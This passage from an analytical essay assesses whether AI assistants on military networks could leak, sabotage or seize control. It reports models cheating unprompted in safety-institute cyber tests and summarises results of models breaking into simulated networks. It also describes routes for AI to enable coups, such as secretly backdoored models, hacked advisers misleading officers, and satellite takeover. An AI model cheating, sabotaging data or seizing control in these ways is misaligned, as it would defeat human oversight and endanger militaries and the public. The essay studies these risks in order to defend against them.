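The leak cases gave a rough upper bound on how often a cleared person seizes a weapon or command: about 6 in 100 million per person per year. It is tempting to apply this to AI. Suppose that 1.3 million military staff each had an AI assistant on a classified network, and that an assistant was no more likely to turn than a cleared person. Then

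1,300,000 × 6 ÷ 100,000,000 ≈ 0.08,

so there would be at most about 0.08 such events a year, or one every thirteen years or so.

The calculation fails because it treats the 1.3 million assistants as separate trials. The human bound came from people who differed in upbringing, politics, debts and grievances, so whether one of them turned was weak evidence of whether the next would. If the assistants are all copies of one model, they all share whatever made one of them turn, and an attacker who learns to exploit it in one copy can exploit it in the rest.

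A fairer count would treat each year of service by each separately trained model as one trial. If the military had used five models for two years each without a seizure, that would make ten trials, and the 95 per cent upper bound on the seizure rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent per model per year. The true rate is almost certainly far lower, but we would need evidence other than the absence of seizures to show that.

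The same average can also describe very different outcomes. If people act independently, 0.08 events a year means one rogue insider every thirteen years on average, and the police can arrest that person. With identical copies of a model, it could mean that nothing happens for a very long time and then 1.3 million assistants go rogue on the same day.

Real copies fall between these extremes. Each one receives different instructions and documents, and its output is partly random. In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), models cheated unprompted in between 7.8 per cent of runs, for Claude Mythos Preview, and 14.1 per cent (67 of 475), for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Copies of the same model shared a tendency to cheat, but most did not cheat. Similarly, many of the agents in the July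 incident did not join the attack.

A shared tendency of this size would still be a serious problem. If one in a thousand of the 1.3 million assistants met a tempting situation on a given day, 1,300 would face one, and at a rate of 10 per cent about 130 would act on it. That is far more than any intelligence agency has had to deal with in a day. But cheating on a test is much milder than sabotage, and AISI says the label need not imply deceptive intent, so we can't infer from these rates how often a model would do something worse.

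The similarity of the copies also makes them easier to guard against. The Army learned almost nothing about its other analysts from Manning's arrest, but a developer that catches one instance misbehaving has a warning about every copy, and can correct or withdraw them all together. This works only if somebody treats the first odd act as a warning, whereas Teixeira's supervisors handled his with an informal memo.

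Another precaution is to use several suppliers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought of how a few people might use AI to take power, recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies may help, although the companies presumably signed for other reasons. It is less clear how independent the models would be. Those in The Decoder's list came from two rival developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, yet all cheated at broadly similar rates.

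### Skill and the simulated networks

Manning and Snowden both asked other people to help them get past the limits of their accounts. A capable model might manage without help. The best public measure of this is a series of tests in which AISI gives a model a target to reach inside a simulated company network.

One of these networks, The Last Ones, involves 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI reported that it averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May, AISI reported, a newer version of Mythos Preview had also become the first model to solve another network, Cooling Tower. In December AISI published results for its hardest network, Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI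 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts for the two models that solved it.

| Network | Results published in 2026 | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
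| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one that a technical fault cut short |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones was small and weakly defended. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route through it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Twelve successes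 in twelve runs imply a success rate above about 78 per cent under the test conditions, with 95 per cent confidence, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

Those conditions mostly favoured the models. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. The network had automatic protection, but no human or AI team was watching for intruders, and some standard Windows protections were off for technical reasons. The network was also small and had no real users. Its lack of the old, half-forgotten equipment that most organisations have probably worked against the models, because such equipment usually makes an attack easier.

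AISI also made a mistake in setting up the network, which let the models reach internal systems from the start. AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise", according to Mathur, and plans to test outside and inside starting points separately. The mistake makes the result less impressive as evidence about hackers abroad but more relevant to insiders, who start inside the network. The models had no login, whereas a model working for the military would have one. They also worked without an internet connection, as a model on SIPRNet would have to.

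*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or a human helper could improve the results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was more cautious, saying in Infosecurity Magazine that the tests do not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, supports the same conclusion. The model succeeded in every simulated network attack, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for evading detection rose only from 51 to 52 per cent, and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI also described Zero Energy as hardened, so the two evaluators may be using the word differently. The tests suggest that models are improving faster at breaking in than at hiding,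 which is good news for organisations that watch their networks closely, though few of the agencies that employed the leakers did so.

A read-only account limited analysts such as Manning, but it might not limit a model. The target in Zero Energy was administrator control of one part of the network, and two models gained it in every run they finished. If a model can do the same on a classified network, the permissions an agency gives it will not determine what it can reach. It would still have no authority over soldiers, and nothing in Zero Energy resembled the codes and crews needed to carry out an order to use a weapon.

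### Getting secrets out and doing damage inside

A model on an isolated network cannot carry out a disc or a printout, as Manning and Teixeira did. To send anything outside, it would need a connection that should not exist or a person to carry the material, knowingly or not. The most likely carriers are people whose job, like Brinksman's, is to move files between classified and unclassified systems. A model might hide something in a file they were going to move anyway. But someone can check each transfer, and a military that already requires two people for copying to removable media could require two people for these transfers too.

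Administrators can also stop a model in ways they cannot stop a leaker. Taking away Manning's access did little good because she had already uploaded nearly everything. If administrators close a model's account and delete its working files, it has nothing left to publish later, as long as no copy is running elsewhere. A model's requests also pass through servers that can record them, and staff would have good reason to read the logs of a model they knew was new and untested.

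A model may more easily disclose classified information to the wrong office than a person would. If it reads files for two offices, it could answer a question from one with information that only the other may see, and it could do this by accident many times a day. This would violate need-to-know rules, but the readers would at least hold clearances, so the harm would usually be smaller than if the files reached the public.

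Isolation protects much less against sabotage, because the damage happens on the network where the model already works. Muneeb Akhter deleted a federal database every 35 seconds on average. If his employer had taken ten minutes to notice and close his account, he would have deleted about 17. A hundred instances working at his pace would have deleted about 1,700 in that time, if there were that many. An agency that relied on noticing and reacting, as Opexus did, would probably be too slow. Backups and an hourly limit on each account's destructive commands would reduce the loss a good deal, and both take less work than watching every instance.

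A model could alter what officers believe as well as reveal what they know. Staff ask models for summaries because they have no time to read the originals, so they could miss a change from "unconfirmed" to "confirmed". They could still compare summaries with the originals, but if they checked one in a hundred at random, they would on average miss about 99 altered summaries before they caught one. Manning could have slanted her reports too, but only those she wrote herself, for one brigade.

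A model still needs a person for any physical step, such as replacing a fuse or opening a safe, and because it has no rank, it would have to persuade someone who does. These limits matter less for sabotaging data than for anything involving a weapon. The main obstacles to leaking, which human insiders overcame with a disc or a printer, are greater for a model, but the obstacles to deleting or altering data are smaller. Because most of the human cases were leaks, they may lead officials to prepare for the wrong kind of harm.

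### The argument that AI could help seize military power

The barriers between the leakers and any weapon depended largely on people, such as crews who check orders and accomplices who might report a plot. Forethought argues that AI could make those people unnecessary. The plotters in its scenarios are mostly human: heads of state, military officers and leaders of AI companies.

The argument starts from the fact that a coup today needs soldiers. Mature democracies rarely see even an attempt, because most soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. If drones and robots replaced enough of them, whoever the machines obeyed would not have to persuade anybody. That person would not need the whole army either. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, as long as they could keep other forces from intervening. It describes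 four ways in which someone could gain control of such a force:

- The military builds its machines to obey one leader, even when his orders are illegal.
- Someone at an AI company secretly trains the models to serve him, and they behave well in tests until he gives an order.
- Someone with far better hacking ability than everyone else takes over many machines at once, which is easier if they share software and therefore share flaws.
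- Someone uses AI to design and build weapons in secret, without human workers who might report it.

A misaligned model could benefit from any of these. Forethought suggests that plotters might rely on misaligned models without knowing it, succeed for a while, and then lose power to them. This is the part of the argument closest to an AI insider taking command.

The argument rests on large assumptions, which Forethought states openly. All four routes need AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design or hacking, and the first three also need fully autonomous weapons in wide use. Forethought says current military systems are not autonomous or common enough for hacking to enable a coup. The risk also grows if one project is far ahead of the others, since rivals with similar models could otherwise check its work and defend against it.

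The assumption about skill looks more plausible than it did in April 2025, when Forethought published the study. No model had then finished even The Last Ones, but within twenty months two had solved Zero Energy. Solving it is still much easier than breaking into thousands of weapons at once while their owners fight back. The other assumption depends on policy. Autonomous weapons will spread only if governments buy them, and governments can decide how many any one person or supplier controls. Forethought recommends that nobody should be able to direct enough of them to stage a coup. It worries that a war, or the fear of one, would push governments to buy quickly and postpone such rules.

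One of its scenarios is a coup that needs no autonomous weapons. Most officers rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than its rivals. A few plotters hack the adviser, and every copy then tells the officers that the coup already has broad support and cannot be reversed. Coups often succeed because people think they already have, so this could work in principle. It would exploit the fact that copies behave alike, which is also why they make poor independent trials. But the plotters of July 1944 lost a battalion because of one telephone call, and an officer who doubted the adviser could also call a colleague, unless officers had stopped checking with each other by then.

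Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, worry less about the weapons themselves because a weapon that escaped control would eventually stop working without fuel, ammunition and maintenance. They compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident, and add that nuclear-armed states have said they prefer to keep AI out of launch decisions. The need for supplies is a strong reason to doubt that machines alone could sustain a long campaign. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they could support a coup, which may need to hold a capital for only a day or two, and Forethought's later scenarios assume robots that could also do the maintenance.

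Dubber and Lazar think the greater danger is software that plans and carries out cyberattacks without human direction, because it can copy itself and needs no supplies. They expect states to build such agents to threaten each other's electricity, fuel and water, and to deploy them before testing them properly. They knew of no public evidence that any state had done so, and thought the last stage of an attack, when the software has to decide for itself what to do, was the hardest to automate. If they are right, the most likely disaster is sabotage like NotPetya rather than the seizure of a weapon such as a missile battery.

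### Satellites as a route to power

Another proposed route is to take over commercial satellites, which often have weaker security than military ones. An attacker who breaks into a ground station may be able to command many satellites, and an AI far more capable than today's might quietly take over hundreds. It could then disturb the GPS signals that aircraft and phone networks use, black out broadcasts in places that depend on satellites, and degrade military communications, which partly rely on commercial operators. In the most ambitious version, it would also use satellite images to blackmail officials and threaten further disruption unless governments gave in.

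The argument assumes that the AI can compromise so many satellites, from a dozen or so companies, without any of the companies noticing. Even if it did, it would gain more power to disrupt than to command. Armed forces authenticate their messages cryptographically, so the AI could block an order much more easily than forge one. Less than 5 per cent of the world's communications travel by satellite, and many telecoms and financial networks have clocks that can keep time for days or months without GPS. One estimate puts the cost to the United States of losing GPS completely at about $1 billion a day, which is painful but well below the daily cost of the COVID-19 pandemic.

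The attack would also reveal which satellites the AI controlled. Their owners could then shut down or repair the ground stations, and several countries have weapons that can destroy a satellite. The AI could not replace lost satellites because it would have no factories or launch sites. Meanwhile, people on the ground could keep switching to cables and atomic clocks.
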